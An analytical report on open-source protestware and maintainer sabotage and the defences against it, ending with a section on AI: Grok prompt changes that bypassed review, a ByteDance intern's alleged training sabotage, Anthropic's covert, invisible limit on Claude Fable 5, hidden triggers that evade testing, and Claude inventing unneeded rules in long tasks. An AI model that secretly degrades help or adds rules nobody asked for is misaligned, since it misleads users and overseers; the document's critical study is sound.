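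The speech argument is strongest for the message in es5-ext, which consisted of words. In colors.js it applies to the flag and the word "LIBERTY" but not to the loop, which would have stopped programs even if it had printed nothing. It can't apply to the wiper, which would have left its victims no explanation.

Some critics add that protestware breaks open source's own rules. *In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022) cites the requirement that a licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons". That requirement covers the terms of the licence, though, not what the code does when it runs. It might apply to another of the paper's examples, a set of cloud-computing modules whose maintainer added terms requiring users from Russia and Belarus to agree that Russia had illegally annexed Crimea. The wiper targeted the same two countries, but its maintainer added no such term.

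Companies also took sides. In the same paper, Kula and Treude describe how GitHub suspended some Russian accounts, which removed years of their owners' comments and code contributions from other people's projects. GitHub later restored them. The database company MongoDB stopped selling to customers in Russia and Belarus. Miller's critics can't claim that open source was free of politics before him, but refusing to sell someone software is very different from destroying their files.

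### What the ethical theories add

*Ethical Considerations Towards Protestware* (Cheong, Kula and Treude, 2023) applies three kinds of moral theory to an imaginary maintainer called Violet. It separates malignant protestware, which damages or takes over a user's device without consent, from benign protestware, which raises awareness without doing harm. The paper focuses on political protests and largely sets aside sabotage for personal or economic reasons, so its analysis fits node-ipc better than colors.js.

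The first theory is Immanuel Kant's version of duty ethics, under which Violet should ask what rule she is following and whether she would want everyone to follow it. If the maintainers of all 2.2 million packages then on npm injected malicious code, the damage would be enormous, and some of that code might disable a hospital's life-support machine. Her rule therefore fails, though a rule that allows maintainers to add a harmless notice of solidarity might pass.

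The answer depends on how Violet words her rule, a familiar difficulty with Kant's test. Miller gave his own wording when he told readers to "do what you think is right, follow your own morals", as ITPro reported. If every maintainer applied that to releases, one who supported the invasion could wipe computers in Ukraine. Squires's rule is no better. Automatic updates depend on people believing what maintainers tell them about new versions, so if every unhappy maintainer disguised sabotage as a bug fix, nobody would accept the updates and the tactic would stop working.

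The second theory judges an act by its consequences, which are hard to measure. Cheong and colleagues ask how Violet could put a number on a small gain in public awareness or on an accidental death. They suggest that maintainers might undo a benign protest in about an hour, while a malignant one would take far longer to repair. Even without exact numbers, the wiper is hard to justify under this theory. It could have destroyed years of someone's work, and because Miller had concealed it, it had almost no chance of persuading anyone about the war. There was also a risk of retaliation, and the security executive Ross Brewer told ITPro that bystanders would suffer if a targeted government hit back.

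The third approach uses four principles from medical ethics: respect people's autonomy, do no harm, do good, and distribute benefits and burdens fairly. Squires had some claim under the last principle, because companies were making money from his work. But he made other developers give up their weekend, which is close to the paper's example of violating autonomy, and much of the burden fell on people who had never profited from his work. The es5-ext message did little harm and might have done some good, though it treated people differently according to their time zone.

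Cheong and colleagues do not give one verdict for every case. They want maintainers to have better ways to air grievances, and warn contributors that any project they help with could become protestware with little say from them.

*In War and Peace* ends with ten questions for researchers. The first, and the most important for this argument, is how well protestware communicates a political message. Kula and Treude distinguish between choosing an effective means to a goal and acting on a conviction whatever the consequences. A maintainer who defends sabotage as effective needs evidence that it works, and nobody has shown that any of these releases changed a reader's mind about the war. One who appeals only to conviction still has to explain why someone else should lose files for it. Another question is what responsibilities other people think maintainers have. The posts about colors.js suggest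 that developers disagree about this, but we can't tell from them how many hold each view.

### The complaint about unpaid work

Squires's complaint has more merit than his conduct in January 2022 suggests. Companies build profitable products on volunteers' code and then treat the volunteers as suppliers. For example, Kula and Treude mention a Fortune 500 company that asked the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, for an immediate response about the log4j flaw.

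One defence of the colors.js sabotage is that it was a short strike that destroyed nothing. A maintainer who only stops work has much less power than a striking employee, because the licence lets companies keep using the existing code for free. Squires had already tried asking for pay and selling a service, and neither had worked, so disruption was one of the few kinds of pressure he had left. Many people accept that a rail strike will inconvenience passengers who have no quarrel with the drivers.

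Squires's sabotage differed from a strike in two ways. Strikers stop working, but Squires interfered with software that other people were running and then claimed to be fixing a bug. Strikers also make demands that their employer can meet. Squires made none in January 2022, so no company could have ended the disruption by paying him.

The sabotage also hurt the wrong people. Amazon had programmers who could merge a fix by the next day, while a small team might have had nobody working that weekend. Marak Squires, who maintained both packages, said most of the donations to faker had come from fellow developers, the group most likely to spend Sunday fixing what colors.js had broken.

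He had more honest options, though none was sure to bring in money. He could have announced a date when he would stop work. He could also have released later versions under stricter terms, such as the Affero General Public License, which Cheong and colleagues suggest because its strong sharing requirements put some companies off. Companies that disliked the new terms could have kept using version 1.4.0 of colors.js, which still worked, without paying him.

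## Which defences would have stopped these releases

After analysing event-stream's payload, Arvanitis and colleagues considered how well a range of defences would have worked against it. They don't describe testing any actual tools, so their conclusions are informed judgements.

| Defence | How it works | Verdict on event-stream |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | A tool examines code without running it | Unlikely to catch it alone, because the attacker had encrypted the payload |
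| Dynamic analysis | A tool runs the code and watches what it does | Highly unlikely to catch it, because the payload ran only under rare conditions |
| Isolating the whole application | The operating system limits what the program can reach | Unclear |
| Isolating each library | Each package gets only the access it needs | Would probably have worked |
| Removing unused code | A tool deletes code that doesn't run in normal use | Might have worked |
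| Relearning the library | A tool studies a package's results and writes a replacement that gives the same ones | Would probably have worked |
| Checking for known flaws | A tool compares installed versions with a list of reported problems | No help, because nobody had reported this one |
| Pinning | The project keeps one exact version | Could have delayed the attack, but probably not stopped it |

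Isolating each library would probably have worked because flatmap-stream only processed data and did not need access to files. The injector had to write the harvester into a file in Copay's barcode library, so a rule denying flatmap-stream file access would have stopped it. Isolating Copay as a whole might not have helped, because the operating system does not distinguish between packages inside one program.

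The verdict on static analysis may be too pessimistic. Arvanitis and colleagues also found that the attacker's data file contained lightly encoded names of decryption functions, and that these would look suspicious in such a package. Without decrypting the payload, a tool could have flagged them for a person to check. But the tool would have had to examine the copy on npm, and these tools usually examine a project's development code, which in this case was clean.

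The same defences give different results against other payloads. Dynamic analysis would have caught the sabotaged colors.js the first time a tool ran it, because the program would have hung. Isolation would not have stopped colors.js, since an endless loop needs no access to files or the network. It also would not have stopped jqwik 1.10.0, which only printed text, something every testing library has to do.

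The node-ipc package exists to pass messages between programs, so an isolation rule that blocked all its communication would have made it useless. A narrower rule could have allowed those messages but blocked access to the location service and the user's documents. For Essential Plugin, isolation would have needed a rule that stopped plugins from changing wp-config.php.

By default, npm 12 blocks dependencies' install scripts and refuses dependencies from code repositories and web addresses outside the npm registry, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). These defaults would not have stopped event-stream, colors.js or node-ipc, because all three came from the registry and did their harm after a program loaded them.

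Pinning would have kept all of these npm releases out of a project that already had a good version, but only until someone updated the dependency, as Copay's developers did by accident. *Pinning Is Futile* examines a weaker form of pinning, in which a project fixes only the versions of its direct dependencies. The researchers simulated what npm would have installed at various past dates and found that this kind of pinning left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. In larger dependency trees, it even increased the risk of receiving a malicious update, because of how npm chooses versions. The researchers suggest that many packages could coordinate their pinning, which would require changes to npm.

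### How long a cooldown would have needed to be

A cooldown can help only if someone exposes a harmful release before the wait ends. The last column of this table covers waits of one, three and seven days.

| Harmful release | What exposed or ended it | Time since release | Shortest wait that would have been long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| node-ipc's wiper | Miller released a clean version | About 15 hours | 1 day |
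| colors.js | Users complained, and Amazon's programmers merged a fix | Within 2 days | 3 days, or perhaps 1 |
| jqwik 1.10.0 | Ramon Batllet reported the hidden line | 2 days | 3 days |
| event-stream's payload | Ayrton Sparling opened a public issue | 46 days | None |
| Essential Plugin | WordPress.org closed the plugins | 242 days | None |

A three-day or seven-day cooldown would have outlasted the first three. The seven-day cooldown would have allowed the malicious flatmap-stream on 12 October 2018, 39 days before Sparling's warning. An Essential Plugin user who waited a week in August 2025 would have seen no sign of the backdoor, because it did no damage until the following April.

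A week's delay before installing would have stopped the three releases published by long-standing owners. It would not have stopped the other two, which came from newcomers who had acquired a project and wanted to steal or plant spam. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense because right9ctrl and the buyer of Essential Plugin needed their code to go unnoticed for a while, whereas Squires's loop was hard to miss.

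The table also makes cooldowns look slightly better than they are. A cooldown only delays a version, so someone still has to remove the harmful version or warn users before the wait ends. With a seven-day cooldown on node-ipc's 10.x line, the wiper in 10.1.1 would have become installable late on 14 March 2022, about fifteen hours before the clean 10.1.3. During those hours a developer could have installed the wiper unless npm had already withdrawn it. Snyk found on 16 March that the two harmful versions were no longer on the registry, but does not say when they were removed.

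jqwik had a similar problem. Link replaced 1.10.0 with a milder version, but any fixed wait applies to the replacement too. A team relying on the cooldown alone could have received the deletion instruction a week late.

### Tests of cooldowns, and the current defaults

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains why Dependabot, GitHub's update service, now waits at least three days before proposing an ordinary update. It cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, several of which lasted only hours, and says a cooldown could have filtered out most of those short-lived releases. In September 2025, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen login to publish malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for about two hours.

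Most of these incidents were caught quickly, and a review of known incidents can't include a dormant backdoor that nobody has found. GitHub warns that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors or sabotage by maintainers. This warning is right for event-stream and Essential Plugin but too pessimistic for colors.js and node-ipc, whose harmful versions caused alarm or disappeared within three days.

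William Woodruff made an influential case for cooldowns in November 2025. Willison (2025) quotes him as calling them "empirically effective", though unable to stop every attacker. Woodruff argued that attackers may prepare for weeks or months but usually have only hours or days once they start the attack. insanitybit (2025) replied in *on dependency cooldowns*, doubting that cooldowns work and pointing out that they also delay bug fixes and security patches. Event-stream was an exception to Woodruff's pattern, because the attacker prepared for about two months and then had 46 days before the first public warning.

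The newest study, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), measures how many projects use cooldowns, not whether they work. Of the 10,000 most popular projects on GitHub, 1,462 were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of these (9.2 per cent) adopted a cooldown. Security was a reason in 83 of the 92 adoptions whose motive the researchers could identify. Where it was the only reason, more than half (43 of 75) followed a warning from an automated checking tool.

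About 64 per cent of the general waiting periods in the study were seven days. Dependabot also lets projects set different waits for bug fixes, new features and larger changes, but each of these settings appeared in fewer than a tenth of the configurations. One project misnamed the setting for a four-day wait, so the wait never took effect, though its developers may have thought they were protected. The researchers excluded that project from the count.

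Most download programs gained this feature only recently. According to Willison (2026), pnpm and Yarn added it in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026. Renovate, another update service, has offered a waiting period since 2019, originally to avoid versions that their authors might soon withdraw.

pnpm's one-day default would have outlasted node-ipc's wiper but not the two days before Batllet's report on jqwik. (jqwik is a Java library, so pnpm could not have installed it anyway.) The rule is also less strict than it sounds. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, lists strict enforcement as off by default. If pnpm nevertheless selects a version that is too new, it adds that version to a list of exceptions and continues, according to release notes from pnpm.

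npm's cooldown, which is off by default, can hold back a security fix. In that case npm keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and reports an error, and the user can then exempt the package from the wait. Dependabot and Renovate exempt security updates from the start, as PyPI notes.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes the more basic criticism that a cooldown treats a trusted maintainer's urgent repair and an attacker's release the same way, though Sonatype still accepts a short wait as a fallback. That equal treatment is partly useful against sabotage, because an exemption for established maintainers would have covered Squires, Miller and Link.

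### The free-rider objection

In April 2026, a week after PyPI recommended cooldowns, Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objected that people who wait to install a release rely on others to install it first. If the release is harmful, those early users suffer and everyone else learns from them.

But a scanner can examine a package without running it on anyone's working computer, and Socket's scanner flagged the stolen node-ipc releases of 2026 within about three minutes. When attackers published malicious versions of litellm, PyPI received its first report after an hour and 19 minutes, and took another hour and 12 minutes to stop distributing them. For telnyx, another Python package attacked in the same campaign, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine. In such cases, waiting gives people who are looking for malware time to find it.

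Paterson's objection is stronger for sabotage by maintainers, because users discovered most of it. People complained about colors.js because their programs had stopped working. Batllet noticed jqwik's hidden line after Dependabot proposed the new version within two days of its release. If his project had used today's three-day default, he would not have seen it that soon. If everyone had waited a week to install colors.js and no one had tested it in the meantime, the same breakdown would have happened a week later and affected many more people at once.

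Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the registry holds each new version for a set time before releasing it to the public. Debian, a version of Linux, makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" edition. Volunteers can knowingly try a waiting version, which is fairer than leaving the risk to whoever has not changed a default setting. WordPress.org's wait of up to 24 hours, with automated review, works similarly and stopped a backdoor in July 2026.

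A queue would be fairer than individual cooldowns, but the wait alone would not catch more quiet attacks. Even Debian's longest wait is less than a quarter of the time that event-stream's payload went unreported. The queue's main advantage is that reviewers know which releases are waiting and can examine them before anyone receives them automatically.

### Comparing packages with their public source

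Comparing the npm package with its source on GitHub could have exposed the malicious addition to flatmap-stream. It would not have exposed the sabotage in colors.js, node-ipc's wiper or jqwik's instruction, because the maintainers put that code in their public source as well.

Batllet made this comparison for jqwik and found that the package matched its source, according to Nesbitt, who writes about package registries. The match showed that nobody had tampered with the package after Link wrote it and that the deletion instruction was part of the official project.

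Nesbitt explains why automated scanners were also unlikely to flag jqwik's addition. They look for signs such as setup scripts, network connections, changes to files and disguised text. The addition printed 68 characters of plain English and used no new operating system functions. The loop in colors.js would probably have looked harmless by those standards too. But node-ipc's wiper showed all of those signs except a setup script, so a modern scanner would have had a good chance of flagging it.

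A reviewer who read the changes in jqwik 1.10.0 would have understood them quickly. Nesbitt doubts that many projects spend their limited reviewing time on a small update to a testing library, and Link's case suggests Nesbitt is right. The source was public from the first day, but the person who reported the problem had noticed strange output.

### Why build records don't restrain an owner

Build provenance, the signed record of where a package was built, can expose a thief only if users notice a change in it or have software that rejects the release. According to npm's manual, the setting for adding provenance is off by default.

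Owners don't need to evade provenance checks, because they control the source code and choose the system that builds it. Nesbitt makes this point about jqwik, whose provenance was correct.

A related feature, trusted publishing, lets a registry accept releases from a named automated workflow without a long-lived key that someone could steal. It protects maintainers from thieves, but maintainers themselves choose which workflows to trust. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that a package can now have several configurations, and that a release needs to satisfy only one. So even if one configuration requires approval, an owner can add another that publishes directly.

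Build records could restrain an owner if someone else controlled the rules. For instance, a company could build a dependency itself from source its staff had reviewed. The review would provide the protection, and the record would show that the company was using the code its staff had approved.

### Staged publishing and two-person approval

Two-person approval addresses the problem more directly, because an owner can't publish without someone else's consent. npm's closest feature is staged publishing, generally available since May 2026, which holds a version until a maintainer approves it. According to npm, any type of publishing key is enough to submit a version. Since September, maintainers have also had to wait for npm's malware scan to finish before approving.

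Staged publishing doesn't guarantee two-person approval, however, because npm's *staged publishing* has no rule that the submitter and approver must be different people. According to npm's *feat*, the proposal for the feature, the ordinary publish command also still works. A project can restrict an automated workflow to staging, but the owner can still change that restriction.

PyPI recommends a similar pause, in which a project's automated release waits for a review from the maintainer's GitHub account. PyPI describes this too as a way to hinder attackers, and it wouldn't stop a maintainer who approved his own release.

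Verdaccio, software that companies use to run private registries, can separate submitting a release from publishing it. In an example from Verdaccio's *staged publishing*, developers may submit releases but only release managers may publish them, so developers can't approve their own work. The release managers still hold the ordinary permission to publish, so the example restrains them less than it restrains developers. A full two-person rule would have to prevent anyone from publishing alone or changing the rule alone.

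Such a rule might have stopped the sabotaged colors.js release. A co-maintainer who tried the new version would have seen it hang, and Squires could not have overridden the objection by removing that person from the project. The rule might also have stopped node-ipc's wiper, if the second maintainer had asked why a messaging package needed encoded text and a location service.

Two-person approval would have done much less against event-stream. The second approver would probably have been Dominic Tarr, who no longer wanted to maintain the package. Reading version 3.3.6 would not have helped either, because the payload arrived later, in flatmap-stream. Two-person approval protects users only if it also applies to the dependencies a package can fetch automatically.

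The flatmap-stream attacker could have met a two-person requirement by creating a second account. The buyer of Essential Plugin could have done the same, or hired someone willing to approve anything. A registry could demand proof that two accounts belong to different people, but those people could still be working together.

In one count, about half of the most downloaded npm packages had a single maintainer. If npm made two-person approval compulsory, those maintainers would have to find a partner before publishing anything, even an urgent security fix. Some would accept whoever offered to help, which is how right9ctrl gained control of event-stream. Registries could avoid this by requiring approval only for packages with very wide reach and providing a paid reviewer when there is no second maintainer. The 391 maintainers who each reached more than 10,000 npm packages in 2018 would have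 been a manageable group to start with.

Approval also does little if the approver doesn't read the release. npm is introducing a way to approve up to 100 packages at once with a single login check. npm instructs maintainers to inspect the contents as needed, but they only have to review names and version numbers on the final screen. These would not have revealed the wiper in node-ipc 10.1.1. npm now keeps a history of approved and rejected versions, but GitHub says only that it is visible to the package's maintainers, so users can't rely on it to find out whether a second person approved a release, let alone read it.

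### Rollback, forks and paying maintainers

Rolling back to an earlier, working version worked well for colors.js, because programs ran again once developers restored version 1.4.0. For node-ipc, Snyk published settings that forced npm to use 9.2.1 or 10.1.0 even when another package specified a newer version. Vue's developers also released repaired versions of their command-line tool, so users didn't have to find the right settings themselves.

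A rollback stops further harm but can't restore overwritten files or make stolen keys secret again. It also needs someone with the authority to act. Tarr had given up his access to event-stream by the time he learned of the attack, so users had to wait for npm. A registry can shorten that delay by keeping staff on call. Two security specialists whose posts are supported by Alpha-Omega, an outside funder, took part in PyPI's response to the litellm attack. This is some evidence that paid emergency work helps, though there is no comparison with how long volunteers would have taken.

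A fork lets a community continue without the saboteur. The replacement for faker succeeded in the long run, but it helped little in the first hours because each project had to switch to it. A fork also needs people willing to maintain it. After the jqwik dispute, Batllet removed the library from his project, and a maintainer of pgjdbc, which connects Java programs to databases, said he would look for a different library. For a small team, switching to an existing alternative may be easier than maintaining a fork.

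Paying maintainers might prevent some sabotage, but no published study appears to have tested this. The strongest case for it is Squires, who had asked companies for a yearly contract long before he broke colors.js. Yet he was already receiving donations, and nobody knows what amount would have changed his mind. A company that paid him through a contract could have required notice before he stopped work, but he could still have published the loop.

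Paying maintainers would not have addressed Miller's anger about the war or Link's objections to AI. It might have kept Shah from selling Essential Plugin, whose revenue was falling, but the business was still profitable when he put it up for sale. Tarr had lost interest, so paying him to continue might have produced a reluctant maintainer. Paying a known developer to take over would have given him an alternative to the stranger who emailed him.

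The money may therefore be best spent on a second maintainer. That person could share the work that wore Tarr out and read releases before they go out, and would already know the project if the first maintainer left. A funder could test the idea by recording how often the second maintainer rejects or corrects a release, since sabotage is too rare to measure the effect directly in a programme covering a few hundred packages.

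## What the cases imply for people who can release AI models

Most people use a large language model as a hosted service, sending text over the internet to a model that runs on a company's computers. The company controls several things that shape the reply. The model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company adds to each conversation before the user's text. Programs called classifiers may examine a request and block or redirect it, and ordinary code connects all these parts. Anyone who can change one of them can change the answers people get without users installing anything.

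Few cases of insiders making harmful or unapproved changes of this kind have become public. Almost everything known about the people responsible comes from the companies.

### Unapproved changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, days after Elon Musk's company xAI released its chatbot Grok 3, a user of X, Musk's social network, asked Grok who spread the most disinformation there and told it to print all its instructions. They included one to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, eWeek reported. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee who thought the change would help had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the instruction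 after users pointed it out.

Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, so one employee's edit reached the public even though xAI reviewed changes to its prompts. By his account, the employee was trying to protect the company from bad publicity, which would make this an unapproved change but not sabotage.

He took the episode as evidence that "the system is working as it should", because xAI lets users see Grok's prompts. He was partly right, since outsiders did catch the problem, but only because someone asked the right question. A chatbot asked for its instructions can also invent some, so users needed xAI's confirmation to be sure.

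At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, one user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked about a baseball player's salary. CNBC got the same kind of reply when it tried. xAI later blamed the same change for Grok casting doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

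This time xAI said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not name the person responsible or say what had happened to them, and Gizmodo complained that the explanation raised more questions than it answered. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing prompts without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

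No outsider has confirmed that either change was unauthorised. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says people have long questioned whether Musk or his lieutenants have interfered with Grok's answers for political reasons, but also notes that Grok has often contradicted Musk's views. Babuschkin said Musk had nothing to do with the February change. Outsiders can't distinguish a rogue employee's edit from one the company ordered and later disowned, but xAI's internal records could probably settle who made each edit and on whose orders.

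### The sentence missing from the published prompts

Two months later, Grok produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to NDTV, xAI said a flawed update had been active for 16 hours and exposed Grok to extremist posts on X, which it then imitated. The fault was in code that ran before the request reached the model, and xAI said it was "independent of the underlying language model".

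xAI quoted some of the instructions it blamed, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison looked for that text in the history of the prompts xAI had published since May and could not find it. He noted that xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and recommended that the company publish each one automatically when it came into use.

An npm user who suspects such a mismatch can download the package and compare it with the public source, but nobody outside xAI can download the prompt that Grok is using at a given moment. xAI's public collection of prompts, grok-prompts, contains only what the company has chosen to put there.

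### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a project to train an AI model. It disclosed this only on 19 October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. Chen reports in the South China Morning Post that the intern had worked in the advertising technology team, and that ByteDance had reported the misconduct to the intern's university and to industry associations.

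ByteDance then sued, alleging that the intern tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode (2024). It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. No court appears to have published a ruling on these allegations.

It is unclear which check the intern got past or how ByteDance found out. According to an online rumour reported by Lv in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, he inserted harmful code using a weakness connected with Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. ByteDance's known responses targeted the intern, and it has not described any change to its own controls.

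ByteDance's descriptions of the harm are hard to reconcile. it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* reports the company's October statement that the incident had not affected its commercial projects, online operations or work on large language models. Lv adds that it did not affect the training project itself. Yet a month later Insurance Journal (2024), carrying a Reuters report, described a lawsuit over a deliberate attack on the infrastructure ByteDance used to train large language models. TechNode's version is the most coherent because it says the intern disrupted a research project but no official product. Wasted research time could justify a claim for damages even if no customer noticed, though it would still contradict the statement that the project was unharmed.

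Unlike a maintainer, the intern had no authority to release anything. He allegedly interfered with a model while his colleagues were still making it, so the main victim was his employer. Someone with the same access could instead try to train a hidden behaviour into a model. That would be more dangerous for users, because a behaviour that rarely appears may be harder to notice than a training run that keeps failing.

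### Packages and models compared

Some companies let people download a model's weights and run them on their own computers. The table separates these models from hosted ones because users have much more control over models they run themselves.

| | npm package | Hosted model | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one person publish alone? | Yes, any owner can | Company rules may forbid it, but Grok's reviewers missed one employee's edit | Depends on the company's rules |
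| Can users inspect a change? | Yes, by reading the code | Only by comparing answers or reading what the company publishes | They can test and study the weights, but cannot read them like code |
| Can users keep the old version? | Yes, by pinning it or saving a copy | Only while the company offers it | Yes, by saving a copy |
| Can users fork it? | Yes, if it is open source | No | Yes, if the licence allows |
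| What can an employer do? | Often there is no employer | Dismiss or sue an employee | Dismiss or sue an employee, but not recall the copies |

Pinning protects users less on a hosted service. A customer may be able to request a particular model version by name, but the provider may still change the prompt, the classifiers or the surrounding code. Keeping the same weights would not have protected anyone from Grok's July update, just as pinning would not have helped the websites that used polyfill.io.

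Hosted models can also become unavailable. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the AI company Anthropic suspended access to those two models on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, following a US government export-control directive. Anthropic said it was working to restore access. Customers of a suspended hosted model have no copy to run, whereas programs that already contained left-pad kept running after it disappeared from npm in 2016.

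npm gives everyone the same archive for a given version, and two users can compare hashes to make sure. A hosted service can treat its customers differently. Anthropic does this openly with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights. In its *System Card* (2026), the document that describes the models and their safety tests, it explains that Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 goes only to vetted partners. The same ability would suit a saboteur. The event-stream attacker had to send the locked payload to everyone in order to reach Copay, but the operator of a hosted model could check who the customer was on its own computers and leave nothing for others to find.

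Downloadable weights give users back some control. xAI has published the weights of an early model, grok-1, and people who saved them can keep using that version whatever the company does to Grok on X. But a fork of a model would inherit any hidden behaviour. The engineers who revived faker could read its old code and decide which versions were safe. A model's weights contain no readable line like the country check in node-ipc, because training spreads a behaviour over a vast number of values that mean little individually.

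Employers and courts have more power over an AI company's staff than npm had over Marak Squires. npm could suspend his account but could not dismiss him, because he did not work there. ByteDance could dismiss its intern, sue him and inform his university. Criminal courts can also punish insiders. A jury found a former Google engineer guilty of economic espionage and of stealing confidential AI technology, according to the US Justice Department, though nobody accused him of altering a model. All these penalties come after the event and require identifying a person who broke the employer's rules.

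### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Squires and Brandon Nozaki Miller, who published node-ipc's wiper, broke no access rules because each was entitled to release his own package. At an AI company, the closest equivalent is a change that the leadership has approved. Nobody has to steal a password or evade review to make such a change, because the reviewers' job is to help carry it out.

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 is a mild but well-documented example. The company disclosed in the system card that it had limited the model's usefulness for people building the most advanced language models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* reproduces the original wording, which gave examples such as building the systems used to train large models or designing specialised chips. This limit would "not be visible to the user", whereas Fable 5 openly handed requests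 about cybersecurity or biology to a less powerful model.

thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the methods that Anthropic listed. The company could change the prompt, so that the model received different instructions from the ones the user had written. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra or adjusted weights while leaving most of the model alone. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

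The company cited safety, saying it worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good protections. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would also work against people willing to ignore the terms.

Critics objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that some were longstanding opponents of Anthropic's closed models, while others were safety specialists who usually agreed with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, said it was appalling that Anthropic would reduce his access in an "under the table fashion".

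Anthropic apologised the next day and agreed to make the limit visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. With an invisible one, Anthropic could target requests more narrowly, make fewer mistakes and release the model sooner. It now called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would instead go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and programs connecting to Fable 5 would receive a reason for the refusal. Willison was pleased but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether.

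The argument about fewer mistakes had another weakness. Users who see a notice when a classifier wrongly flags their request can complain. But a student who received a deliberately weak answer would probably have blamed the model or the question, so Anthropic would have lost a useful source of reports about its errors.

The case resembles jqwik 1.10.0, whose maintainer, Johannes Link, announced his policy on AI agents but hid how the software enforced it. Anthropic disclosed more than Link did, since it described the restriction and its methods on the day of release. But the description was one paragraph in a 319-page document, and a user whose answer had been weakened would have seen no sign of it. The likely harm was wasted time and money, along with poor technical advice that a researcher might have trusted. The restriction did not include an instruction to delete a user's files.

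"Sabotage" is therefore a strong word for it, though understandable from someone who had paid for the model's best answer. A company may refuse to help with a kind of work, but pretending to help is harder to defend, because users who don't know that the help is limited won't know to look elsewhere. Squires's talk of fixing a "zalgo bug" made his conduct worse for the same reason.

The episode also left users suspicious. In November 2026 some complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects, according to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026). Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed part of the problem to "excess caution", in which Claude makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, in the later Opus 5.5 and in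 its internal work. The company suggested asking Claude to review these rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

Arbus's explanation is plausible, especially because the fault also affected Anthropic's own staff. But users can't check it, because a model failing by accident can give answers that look just like those of a model its owner has limited.

### Finding a hidden behaviour from outside

Suppose independent testers had examined Fable 5 before anyone knew about the limit, using requests chosen at random from everyday traffic. If 0.03 per cent of requests triggered it, the chance that at least one of *n* requests would do so is 1 − 0.9997ⁿ:

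| Requests sent | Chance of triggering the limit at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 25.9% |
| 10,000 | 95.0% |

Testers could have triggered the limit without noticing it. Among 10,000 replies, about three would have been weaker than they should have been, and none would have been labelled. To recognise those three, testers would have needed the same model's answers without the limit, which only Anthropic and perhaps its partners could obtain. Testers could have targeted the limit by sending many questions about AI research, but only if they already suspected a restriction on that subject.

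A saboteur could choose a far narrower trigger, such as a secret phrase that no ordinary user would type, which random testing would be very unlikely to find. The programmer who unlocked event-stream's payload had the encrypted text and a list of possible keys, but someone testing a hosted model has neither.

Visible safeguards also make a model difficult to measure, but testers can see when they intervene. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5's safeguards interfered with independent tests after launch. Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56 per cent if testers counted refusals as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 per cent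 of those redirected to it. The combined figure was 22.0 per cent, which implies that the safeguards redirected about 15 per cent of the tasks. If the limit had been hidden, the testers could have reported only the combined figure and would have mistaken it for the model's real ability.

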